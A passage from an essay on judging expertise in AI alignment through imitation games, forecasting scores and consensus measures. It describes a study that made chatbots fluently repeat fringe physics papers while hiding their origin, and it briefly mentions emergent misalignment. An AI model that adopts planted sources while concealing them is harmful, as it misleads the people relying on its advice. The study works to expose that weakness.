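where a verdict of "can't tell" counts only in the total. The score is 1 if the judges always find the member and about 0 if they are guessing.

A candidate who imitates experts poorly can easily pass a game with few exchanges. Suppose the funder uses nine judges, each reading a different exchange, and fails the candidate if at least seven of them pick out the real member. If the judges were only guessing, the candidate would fail 9 percent of the time. But if each judge had a 70 percent chance of spotting the candidate, the candidate would still pass 54 percent of the time. With 100 exchanges and a cut-off of 59 correct picks, the same candidate would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

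### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins and Evans began in 2004 with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, but most people have heard very little from anyone with perfect pitch. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, judges could not distinguish people with long exposure to a group's talk from its full members, but could pick out people without that exposure. Colour-blind people could therefore pass as having normal colour vision, while people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it.

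In later games, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. This fits the same explanation, since blind people hear sighted people talk all the time, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss their experiences.

A reviewer in American Scientist objected that seeing colours is a normal human capacity, and that calling it an expertise stretches the word too far. A colour-blind adult has also had decades of practice at talking about colour, whereas nobody has had that much exposure to AI alignment. So the games show a funder that people can learn to talk like members of a group without sharing their experience, but not how long this takes in a technical field.

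### A sociologist among physicists

After years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins tested whether he could pass for one. One physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven could not tell which was which and two thought Collins was the physicist. A blog post, *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, says that seven of the nine chose Collins, but a news report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), agrees with his account.

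The organisers made the test easier in some ways. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and they removed obvious signs of style from the answers. These rules helped the judges concentrate on technical understanding, but they also excluded much of what Collins could not do. He says he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. Because all nine judges read the same two sets of answers, the result also depended heavily on how well one physicist answered that day.

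About ten years later, when Collins was spending less time with the physicists, he repeated the test with eight new questions and more players. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
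|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave each other, and clearly more than they gave the astronomers. General scientific training was evidently a poor substitute for years of talking to specialists in the field.

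The marks also show that the funder could organise an imitation game but shouldn't mark it. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone between 17 and 20. A panel from neighbouring fields might not do much better. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers, and on average they gave the specialists 22 and everyone else, including Collins, 18, but one of the two physicists marked close to randomly.

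Collins thought he was right and all the physicists were wrong on one question, which was why a detector should be built underground. His answer was changes in air density caused by wind, which physicists had worried about ten years earlier. They had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Someone who learns a field by talking to its members has to keep talking to them to stay up to date. A language model whose training data end on a particular date probably has the same problem, although being able to search recent papers partly solves it.

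### Whether talk alone is enough

Collins and Evans's conjecture that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner came out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a computer could not be intelligent without a body, because people understand the world by acting in it. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth and could do little physically, yet she spoke fluently.

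Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, which gave her some of the experience that language depends on. Collins thought this conceded the main point, because it meant that a person needs very little of a body to learn an enormous amount from conversation. In his view, a community needs bodies and practical activities to develop a language, but an individual can learn that language without taking part in the activities. For example, a person who has never held a racket can learn to talk well about tennis from people who play it.

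Collins also argues that large projects would be impossible otherwise. The people who design a detector's mirrors must coordinate with the people who analyse its data, though neither group can do the other's job. Managers must choose between technologies they could not build themselves. Dreyfus would have said that these managers don't fully understand the work, but they often understand it well enough to make good decisions.

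The strong version of the conjecture is hard to test. Researchers have to show that a player who fails had enough exposure to the language, and that a player who passes became fluent through language alone. Collins and Evans expected their games with blind people to reveal a limit and were surprised when they didn't. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical involvement in an activity tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans answered that such people also hear more of the relevant talk, so the finding doesn't show whether the involvement or the talk made the difference. They have since accepted that the conjecture needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

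The funder does not need to settle this dispute. Collins passed without being able to do physics, so passing doesn't by itself show that a candidate can do research, even if practical experience usually makes people more fluent.

### Passing as a member of a rival school

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version of the game, which he called an ideological Turing test. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain their opponents' views while conservatives could not. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to hide among several liberals while other liberals questioned the group and tried to find the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

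The funder could adapt the test by asking the theorist to answer some questions as an experimentalist would, mixing these answers with those of three real experimentalists, and having other experimentalists look for the impostor. The experimentalist would then try to pass as a theorist. This is harder than writing a summary that the other side accepts as fair, since a rival may approve a bland summary out of politeness. The test works better with questions that can't be answered from a caricature of the other school, such as which of that school's well-known results is least convincing, and why.

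If the theorist passes and the experimentalist is easy to spot, the funder has some reason to give less weight to the experimentalist's criticisms of theory. But one school may be easier to imitate, perhaps because its members publish more or agree with each other more often. The funder could check this by having several people from each school try to pass as members of the other.

A candidate who fails may still be right to reject the other school's views. Most astronomers would probably do badly at passing for astrologers, but that is no reason to doubt their opinion of astrology. The test is more useful when both sides have arguments that a competent critic ought to know.

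### Language models as pretenders

Language models seem well suited to the imitation game, because they learn mainly from text and the game tests only language. Researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona and had interrogators talk to it and to a person at the same time. The interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 reached 56 percent, which was not significantly different from chance. GPT-4o reached 21 percent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23 percent.

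A score of 73 percent means that interrogators picked the model much more often than the real person. They must have been relying on signs of humanity that the model displayed more strongly than people did. The score is weak evidence of expertise, since a relaxed tone may have mattered more than knowledge. For the same reason, an AI system that knows the field well could fail a standard Turing test by writing too neatly or knowing too many facts. In Collins's repeat test, markers scored each answer for its understanding of physics. That method would suit an AI system better than asking who wrote the answer.

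In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a group of language models to write a journal paper about a fictional discovery, in which the LIGO detectors had observed a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's method of measuring the masses. The prompt asked for a paper, not criticism, and the researchers did not report how people responded to it, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from following instructions. Still, a gravitational-wave physicist would be unlikely to write the paper without mentioning these problems.

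In their main demonstration, the researchers made two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one specialising in gravitational waves and the other in the fine structure constant, a number that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists spent about ten hours per subject choosing ten papers from viXra, a website for unorthodox work that mainstream physicists mostly ignore. The team uploaded the papers and told the models to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to reveal where they came from. The team did not retrain the models.

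The team then asked five questions about the fine structure constant and six about gravitational waves. The physicists scored the standard model's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the customised models' between 0 and 2. One question was whether a deeper law could explain the constant. The physicists would say that nobody knows yet, but the customised model's answer was yes, with a list of ten derivations. Team members who weren't physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

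It isn't surprising that a model repeats papers its users tell it to trust, and the study does not show that the model judged the papers to be sound. A physicist paid to defend the same papers might sound just as convincing. The funder should worry about how little effort it took to change the model's answers while keeping them fluent. Someone could give an AI adviser ten papers from one alignment school and similar instructions, and the funder could not easily tell from a conversation.

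Collins and colleagues say the uncustomised model got good marks because mainstream physics dominates the internet. Alignment lacks such a mainstream, so even an uncustomised model's opinions on disputed questions may depend on which school has written the most.

### What experts say to each other

Physicists judge a claim partly by who makes it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of detectors. One respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had accomplished little in science, and the same few people seemed to write and cite most of the journal's papers. They also recognised something in the style that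 was hard to define.

Much of this is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down or cannot fully state. Collins and Thorne argue that researchers acquire it mostly by talking, often within closed groups, especially when a scientific idea is new. By the time a consensus reaches the published literature, researchers have mostly decided which ideas to take seriously. Language models learn from the literature but not from these conversations, so they should be least reliable about the newest work.

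When physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, Collins noticed that he could follow the physics with a little help but no longer knew whose objections to take seriously. He saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He knew only about 20 of them, and he thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

An outsider who relies on the written record can be badly misled. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose claims to have detected the waves had lost credibility, published a paper reporting new evidence for them. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that none of them had read it. Almost twenty years later, it passed the automatic screening of the preprint server arXiv. Current models can probably do better than that software, partly because Collins has since written about the case. They can also look up an author's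 record or check who cites a journal, so they can find some of the physicists' reasons for not reading the paper. They still can't look up what nobody publishes, such as which careful-looking researchers often make mistakes.

Collins and Thorne also discuss a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. ChatGPT got the variant wrong in 2023, and models got it right about a year later. They attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or to corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. When they invented another variant, a panel of models answered it very differently from a panel of people. This is evidence that familiar wording can lead models to give familiar answers. It doesn't show that their reasoning never improves, because models have since solved research problems in mathematics whose solutions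 nobody had written down.

Some philosophers think that models can have tacit knowledge. Céline Budding, for example, argued in 2025 that they meet the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of it. Roughly, Davies holds that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal structure causes all the behaviour that fits the rule. A model could meet this definition if one internal state caused all its answers about a city's location, but not if it stored a separate answer to every question.

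Budding and Collins could both be right, because Budding's claim is about how a model organises what it has learned, while Collins's is about what it had a chance to learn. A model may have tacit knowledge of English grammar, which appears in every sentence of its training data, and still not have learned about a warning that physicists give each other only over lunch.

Language models may be better able to pass for experts in alignment than in gravitational-wave physics. Alignment researchers argue in public more than most scientists do, and their online posts and comments contain complaints about other people's work and many half-formed ideas. But the discussions inside AI companies are mostly private. If a company gave a system access to its internal messages and meeting transcripts, the system might learn some of what is said there, so the funder should ask what a particular system has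 been able to read.

### What a pass in alignment would show

Passing an imitation game would be good evidence that a candidate isn't bluffing. Suppose that fluent candidates pass 90 percent of the time and outsiders who have read a few articles pass 10 percent of the time. A fluent candidate is then nine times as likely to pass as an outsider, so a pass should raise even odds of fluency to 9 to 1. But if researchers who can advance the field and people who can only discuss it both pass 90 percent of the time, a pass wouldn't help the funder tell which kind of candidate had applied.

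Talking is harder to separate from doing in conceptual alignment research, because researchers there work mainly by reading, writing and arguing. A candidate who answered a judge's question with a good new argument would be contributing to the field as well as showing fluency. But candidates in the game have little reason to do this, because judges look for answers that sound like a member's. A familiar answer usually has a better chance than an original one, and a researcher with unusual ideas might even fail. The funder could address this by asking judges to mark separately any answer that taught them something.

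Fluency is still useful in an adviser. Collins thinks peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on it, since they often have to assess work they have never done. Even if it can't tell which school is right, an AI system that could pass for an expert in several schools could help the funder understand a proposal, find the objections a rival would raise, or notice when two researchers use one word for different things.

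The judges' approval also can't show that their school is right. Collins argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy, because he takes expertise to mean fluency in a group's ways of thinking and acting. Experienced astrologers could run an excellent imitation game and reliably expose anyone who hadn't studied astrology. A language model might pass with both the theorists and the experimentalists. Since the two schools contradict each other about the value of experiments on today's models, it would have passed at least once by giving a wrong answer.

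## Scoring predictions that can be settled soon

When two schools contradict each other, events sometimes show which was wrong. The funder could ask every candidate for predictions about the next year or two, record them, and score them once the outcomes are known. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise, and this method gives each candidate a track record that the funder can check.

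### The Brier score

Candidates should state probabilities, because a careful forecaster is seldom certain. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

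A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability q but announces p expects to score

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the funder used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would give the better expected score. Exaggerating can also improve a candidate's chances under a proper rule if the whole grant goes to whoever scores best, because a candidate who expects to finish second has little to lose by making a few risky forecasts.

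The questions need as much care as the scoring. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that experts write forecasting questions to be unambiguous and measurable, which also makes them highly constrained. "Will alignment research go well next year?" is too vague to score. A usable question could ask whether a named model will deceive users in fewer than 5 percent of the cases in a named test by a fixed date. The candidates should not be able to decide the answer themselves, for example by delaying an experiment. They should also disagree about the answer, since a question can't distinguish between candidates who all give it the same probability.

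### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky helped found the institute that became MIRI, and Christiano was one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his forecast as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent.

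The two forecasts originally covered slightly different events. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" about a public challenge, then noticed that its rules required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. He restated his forecast as a more than 16 percent chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and working under its time limits. A system finished in October 2025, after that year's contest, could have met Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent.

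AI systems reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. One commenter at first doubted that the announcement met the terms, but another later reported that the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. A participant in that market had avoided such doubts by writing a rule for conceding, which required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold.

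| | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score after a yes | 0.706 | 0.846 |
| Brier score if the answer had been no | 0.026 | 0.006 |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both did worse on this question than someone who had said 50 percent. Yudkowsky had given yes, the correct answer, a probability of 16 percent and Christiano had given it 8 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2. A funder who had thought the two equally likely to have the better view of the question should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If the answer had been no, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for no was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent.

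Even 2 to 1 is too much if the funder wants to know whose general outlook is better. Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought an increase of about 5 percent was more reasonable because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano then moved the claim to a footnote. He described the forecast as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

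Christiano also wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It might, for instance, raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. A funder can learn from such a statement whatever the result, because it commits the forecaster to treating that result as evidence.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and another is always 14 percentage points off. By the formula above, the first will have a better Brier score by an average of 0.14², or about 0.02, per question. Luck will often hide this advantage. If the true probabilities are near 50 percent, the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15.

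The funder might accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of questions this takes is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ mean difference)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. With these figures it is 7.84 × 56.25, or about 440 questions.

The calculation assumes the questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. One new model can raise the scores on five benchmarks in the same week, which rewards an optimist five times for one correct guess. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the funder needs three times as many questions, or about 1,320. Few researchers will answer that many for a grant application.

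### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest relevant test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in each question's field were almost equally accurate.

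They were not equally accurate about AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

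Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts' median forecasts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A funder who looked only at the overall scores would miss that the experts had done better on AI.

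Individual forecasters in both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that predicted current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The funder should enter both formulas as extra candidates, because a person who can't beat them has not yet shown any expertise. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, so someone who only wants good forecasts may do better to combine the candidates' forecasts than to pick one candidate.

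The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Chance has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, which could hide a weak relationship. Still, the short-term results give no reason to trust one side more than the other about long-run risks. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030.

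A larger group of forecasters produced a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was close on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40 percent, and the best model reached 40.7. But they expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

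### Judging old predictions

Most candidates have never entered a forecasting tournament, so critics and supporters search their past writing for predictions. Garfinkel (2022) did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, when many people were giving weight to Yudkowsky's view that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He argued that they should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

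Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and argued that it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel added a more disputable example from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

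Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make a better impression. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about deference and should have explained how he found the examples. He also said he might drop the example about theoretical arguments for AI risk. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

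Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many researchers have no embarrassing predictions because they never made a bold one. Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still give considerable weight to the worldview behind them. He also warned that Garfinkel's method favours people who report opinions they have already averaged with everyone else's. Rohin Shah, another researcher, answered that the exact weight can matter a great deal. If a funder divides money by weight, lowering a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

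Ngo's argument is stronger when the funder is deciding which ideas deserve a hearing, and Garfinkel's is stronger when the funder needs a probability. But the funder can't measure someone's overconfidence from a list of misses alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence will be wrong about ten times. A critic could list all ten, and an admirer could reply by citing the Olympiad prediction. The funder would need every prediction and the probability attached to each.

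The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, reviewed its whole forecast for the first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it concluded that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, though it admitted that some had been easy.

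The overall grade depends on choices that outsiders would have to check. The group averaged its predictions by category, which gave 65 percent, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging them individually would have given 75 percent. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in one trajectory from the group's model and 0.66 times as fast as in the one it originally published, which contained an error. The group has an interest in the result, but its grade is more believable because it chose the less flattering average and disclosed its error.

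A scenario is also hard to score because it doesn't assign a probability to each event. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones can be useful even if they are unlikely. If a story makes 15 independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is under 4 percent. The story's failure to match events exactly is therefore very weak evidence against its authors.

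A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that, although the group could grade its forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, until something went badly wrong nobody could grade a claim that a model was aligned. This objection matters more to the funder.

### Predicting experimental results

Experiments are closer to the funder's interests than revenue is, and their results often arrive within weeks. Researchers can also keep a result secret until everyone has made a forecast. Before the paper on emergent misalignment, where narrow training causes wider misbehaviour, was published, surveyed experts found the result highly unexpected. The timing of the survey matters because people who have already heard a result tend to think they would have predicted it. Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the field's understanding of how models generalise. It favours one candidate over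 another only if one of them had given the result a higher probability.

Language models have done well in some tests of this kind. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was genuine. The models were right 81 percent of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two research ideas had performed better on benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, a system they had trained for the task was right 64 percent of the time and human experts 49 percent, no better than guessing. General-purpose models also did no better than guessing on the full set of questions.

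A theorist, an experimentalist and the AI system that offered to advise the funder could all take the same kind of test on unpublished alignment experiments. The results would show who understands how current models behave. They would be weaker evidence of who can judge whether an experiment is worth running, because someone else has already chosen the question.

AI systems have also improved at forecasting world events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best model on its benchmark, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so newer ones may already have done so. The 0.02 gap is the same size as in the sample calculation, and an AI system can answer 440 questions in an afternoon. The funder should use questions whose answers nobody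 knows yet, so that a model can't recall them or look them up.

### Questions on which the schools differ

The theorist could object that this scoring doesn't test the main disagreement. Theorists and experimentalists may expect the same benchmark results next year but disagree about whether those results mean that a far more capable system will be safe. Epoch AI gives a similar example from debates about when AI will match people at most work. Lifland expects this much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and a crucial part of their disagreement is how much benchmarks show about progress towards it. Both could forecast every benchmark correctly and still disagree about when AI will reach that level.

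The experimentalist could reply that a school with a real disagreement should be able to name some observation it expects and its rival doesn't. The funder could ask each applicant for 20 questions about such observations and have both give probabilities for all 40. Because each applicant writes half the questions, neither can limit the test to questions that favour them.

Questions like these are much more informative than general ones. Suppose the experimentalist gives a 70 percent chance that a method for stopping deception in a current model will still work on the developer's next model, and the theorist gives 30 percent. If the experimentalist's probabilities are right for a set of similar questions, the mean difference in Brier score is 0.16 and its standard deviation is about 0.37. By the same formula, about 40 questions are needed instead of 440.

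Predictions that can be settled soon may be hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky named events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that it was very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

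An applicant who can't name any near-term disagreement may still be right. The theorist might expect current methods to keep working until systems become far more capable than people, and then to fail. In that case, neither the theorist's nor the experimentalist's record of predicting next year's experiments would be evidence about the later failure, so the funder would have to judge that claim in some other way.

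### When everyone follows the best record

Even perfect records can mislead a community that relies on them too early. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang built a computer model of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more reliably than others. All the scientists can see how accurately the others have predicted past tosses.

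Huang compared two versions of the model, averaging the results of hundreds of runs. In one, scientists ranked their colleagues by track record but formed beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also moved their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Each scientist had a fixed level of selectiveness, ranging from listening only to the top 5 percent of colleagues to listening to the top half.

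Listening to the best forecasters made the community less accurate on average. The scientists whom others relied on most were also a poorer guide to who had accurate beliefs. After a few coin tosses, some of the best records belong to people who have been lucky. Others adopt their opinions, including the mistaken ones, and soon nearly everyone believes much the same thing. More tosses then do little to distinguish good judges from bad ones, because their predictions are almost identical. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the sample-size formula gives about 16,000 tosses to distinguish someone who says 70 percent from someone who says 72 percent.

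Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when scientists waited until they had seen 50 tosses before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their sources at random, because those scientists sometimes listened to poor forecasters. Waiting is much harder in a science where each result takes months than it is with coin tosses.

The outcome depends on the model's assumptions. Huang discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which communities do learn whom to trust. The scientists in that model change their sources slowly, see only the results of those they consult, and can learn how many colleagues to rely on. The danger therefore seems to come from fast, public rankings rather than from the records themselves.

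If a funder publishes a scoreboard, researchers might start copying the leader to win the next grant. A single funder who only reads the scoreboard does not cause this problem. A funder who plans to publish could collect forecasts privately, have each candidate commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, and release the scores only after enough questions have been settled. An AI system should answer under the same conditions, since otherwise it might score well only by copying the leader.

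## Measuring expertise without an answer key

Nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known, which may take decades for the theorist's claims about far more capable systems. Other judgments, such as whether a definition of a goal is useful, may never have an outcome to check against. Researchers in several fields have developed ways to rate judges without an answer key (a set of accepted correct answers). These methods need only the judges' responses, so the funder could try them immediately.

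### Consistency and discrimination

A good judge of proposals should rate different proposals differently, and should give the same proposal about the same rating twice. Weiss and Shanteau combined the two requirements in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is

variation between cases ÷ variation between repeats of the same case

The numerator is the variance of the judge's average ratings for each case, multiplied by the number of times each case was rated. The denominator is the average variance among the judge's ratings of the same case. Suppose three people rate three proposals out of 10, then rate them again a month later.

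| Judge | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 9, then 7 | 4, then 6 | 3, then 1 | 9 |
| Erratic reader | 8, then 4 | 3, then 7 | 6, then 2 | 0.25 |
| Page counter | 3, then 3 | 6, then 6 | 9, then 9 | Infinite |

The careful reader's average ratings are 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9. Multiplying by 2, because each proposal was rated twice, gives 18. The two ratings in each pair differ by 2, so the variance within each pair is 2, and the index is 18 ÷ 2 = 9. Someone who rated a large number of proposals at random would score about 1.

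A reviewer who rates proposals by page count, with longer ones rated higher, gets the best possible score, because the same proposal always gets the same rating and the denominator is therefore zero. A phrenologist who measured skulls carefully would also score very well, since the readings would differ between skulls but not between repeat measurements of the same skull. The funder could expose the page-counting reviewer by adding blank pages to a proposal and seeing whether its rating rose. But this test works only if the funder knows that length is irrelevant, and alignment schools disagree about which features of a proposal matter.

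Psychologists have tested the index on tasks with known answers. They ranked 12 experienced golfers by how close their putts stopped to a target, then by the index, which used only how far each ball travelled. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. The index therefore reflects some real skill, at least among people who are all trying to do the right task.

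The measure did less well in a test with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The groups' scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots distinguished best between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. In a second study, the researchers added a task to make it harder to rely on memory, and scores were related to flight experience. Only qualified pilots took part in that study, so it does not show whether the new procedure would have separated them from the geography students.

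An AI system doesn't remember an earlier conversation unless someone gives it access, so it can't otherwise repeat its earlier ratings from memory. But a developer can often set a model to give nearly the same answer every time, which would raise its consistency score without improving its judgment. The funder could reword each proposal between ratings to check that the model responds to the content.

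A low score is more useful than a high one. If a candidate rates the same proposal 9 in March and 3 in April without learning anything new, at least one rating is a poor guide to the proposal's quality. The funder should still make sure the proposals differ in quality, since even an excellent judge would score badly on three equally good ones.

### Competence from agreement

Another approach is to compare judges with each other. Anthropologists often need to do this because they don't know the answers to the questions they ask about another culture. James Boster asked Aguaruna people to name the varieties of manioc growing in a garden. Those who agreed most with everyone else were also the most consistent when he asked again, which he took as a sign that they knew more.

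Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, known as cultural consensus theory. It estimates each judge's competence, meaning the probability that the judge knows the answer to a question and doesn't have to guess. The model has three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to every judge.
- Judges answer independently, so they agree only because they know the answers or happen to guess alike.
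- Each judge is equally competent on all the questions.

For yes/no questions, the first step is to correct the agreement between two judges for lucky guesses:

corrected agreement = 2 × (share of matching answers) − 1

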